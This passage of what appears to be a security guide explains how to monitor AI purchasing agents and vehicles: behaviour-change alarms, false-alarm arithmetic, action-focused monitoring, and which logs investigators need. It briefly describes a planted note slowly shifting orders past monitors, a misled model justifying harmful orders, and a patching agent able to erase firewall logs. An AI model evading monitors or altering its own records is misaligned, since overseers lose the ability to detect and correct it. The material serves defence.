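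The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend learning an agent's normal behaviour and raising an alarm when it changes. This works best for an agent with a narrow job. If the purchasing agent has bought from the same 30 suppliers for a year, an order to a new one stands out. But if a false note gradually shifted orders from one approved supplier to another, the change would look like an ordinary business decision. The agencies also warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, so some alarms have to restrict the agent's permissions automatically.

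Rare attacks make alarms unreliable even when the detector is good. Suppose a company's agents read a million items, ten of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then produces about 9.9 true alarms and 9,999.9 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is

(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) = 9.9 / 10,009.8 ≈ 0.1%

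If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need more than 800 hours to find ten attacks, and they would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before that. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly reduce this work, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 100,000.

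The company can get a better result by monitoring the agents' actions instead of everything they read. Suppose only 2,000 of the million items lead an agent to try something consequential, such as changing a contact or ordering from a new supplier, and all ten malicious items are among them. The same detector would give about 20 false alarms and ten true ones on those 2,000 cases, so a third of the alarms would be real. Staff could investigate all of them in an afternoon. The company would miss attacks that have only minor effects, but those are the least important to catch.

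Requiring a second detector to agree with the first can also help. If the second has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, this reduces the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keeps nearly all the true ones. But two detectors that rely on similar language models will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A check in ordinary code, such as whether the supplier is new, is more likely to fail on different cases.

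The right response to an alarm also depends on how disruptive the response is. Holding an order for an hour disrupts little, so the company can do it automatically even if most alarms are false. Shutting down all purchasing needs better evidence that the alarm is real.

### Which records an investigator needs

After a bad order, an investigator has to find out what the agent read, what it did and why the software allowed it. Running the agent again may not reproduce the failure, and a web page it read may have changed, so the records have to preserve the original run. For the purchasing agent they should include:

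- the clerk's request, and the identity under which the agent acted
- the exact text the model received, with the source and time of each part
- the versions of the model, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions
- every note the agent retrieved or wrote
- every tool call, with its details and result, including calls that failed or that a policy blocked
- every change to the agent's permissions
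- messages to and from other agents
- each approval, with the name of the approver and what the screen showed.

The agencies also recommend recording the agent's internal reasoning. This record can suggest where to look, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a misled model can write a plausible justification for a harmful order. A log of tool calls is more reliable, provided the software around the model records it rather than the model itself.

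The agent must not be able to alter the records. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Either measure would have protected the firewall logs in their example of the patching agent.

The delivery vehicle needs different records. An investigator would want the raw sensor data from before and after the alarm, each sensor's reading when the sensors disagreed, the map and model versions, and the time the vehicle entered each fallback state. Without the raw data, an investigator who reads "stop sign not detected" in a summary can't tell whether the sign was missing or had a sticker on it. Storing every camera image for months would be expensive and would record many passers-by, so an operator might keep a few minutes of data continuously and save it only when the sensors disagree, the vehicle brakes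 hard or somebody reports an incident. This approach would save nothing from an attack that triggered none of these, such as a slow drift in position that no sensor contradicted.
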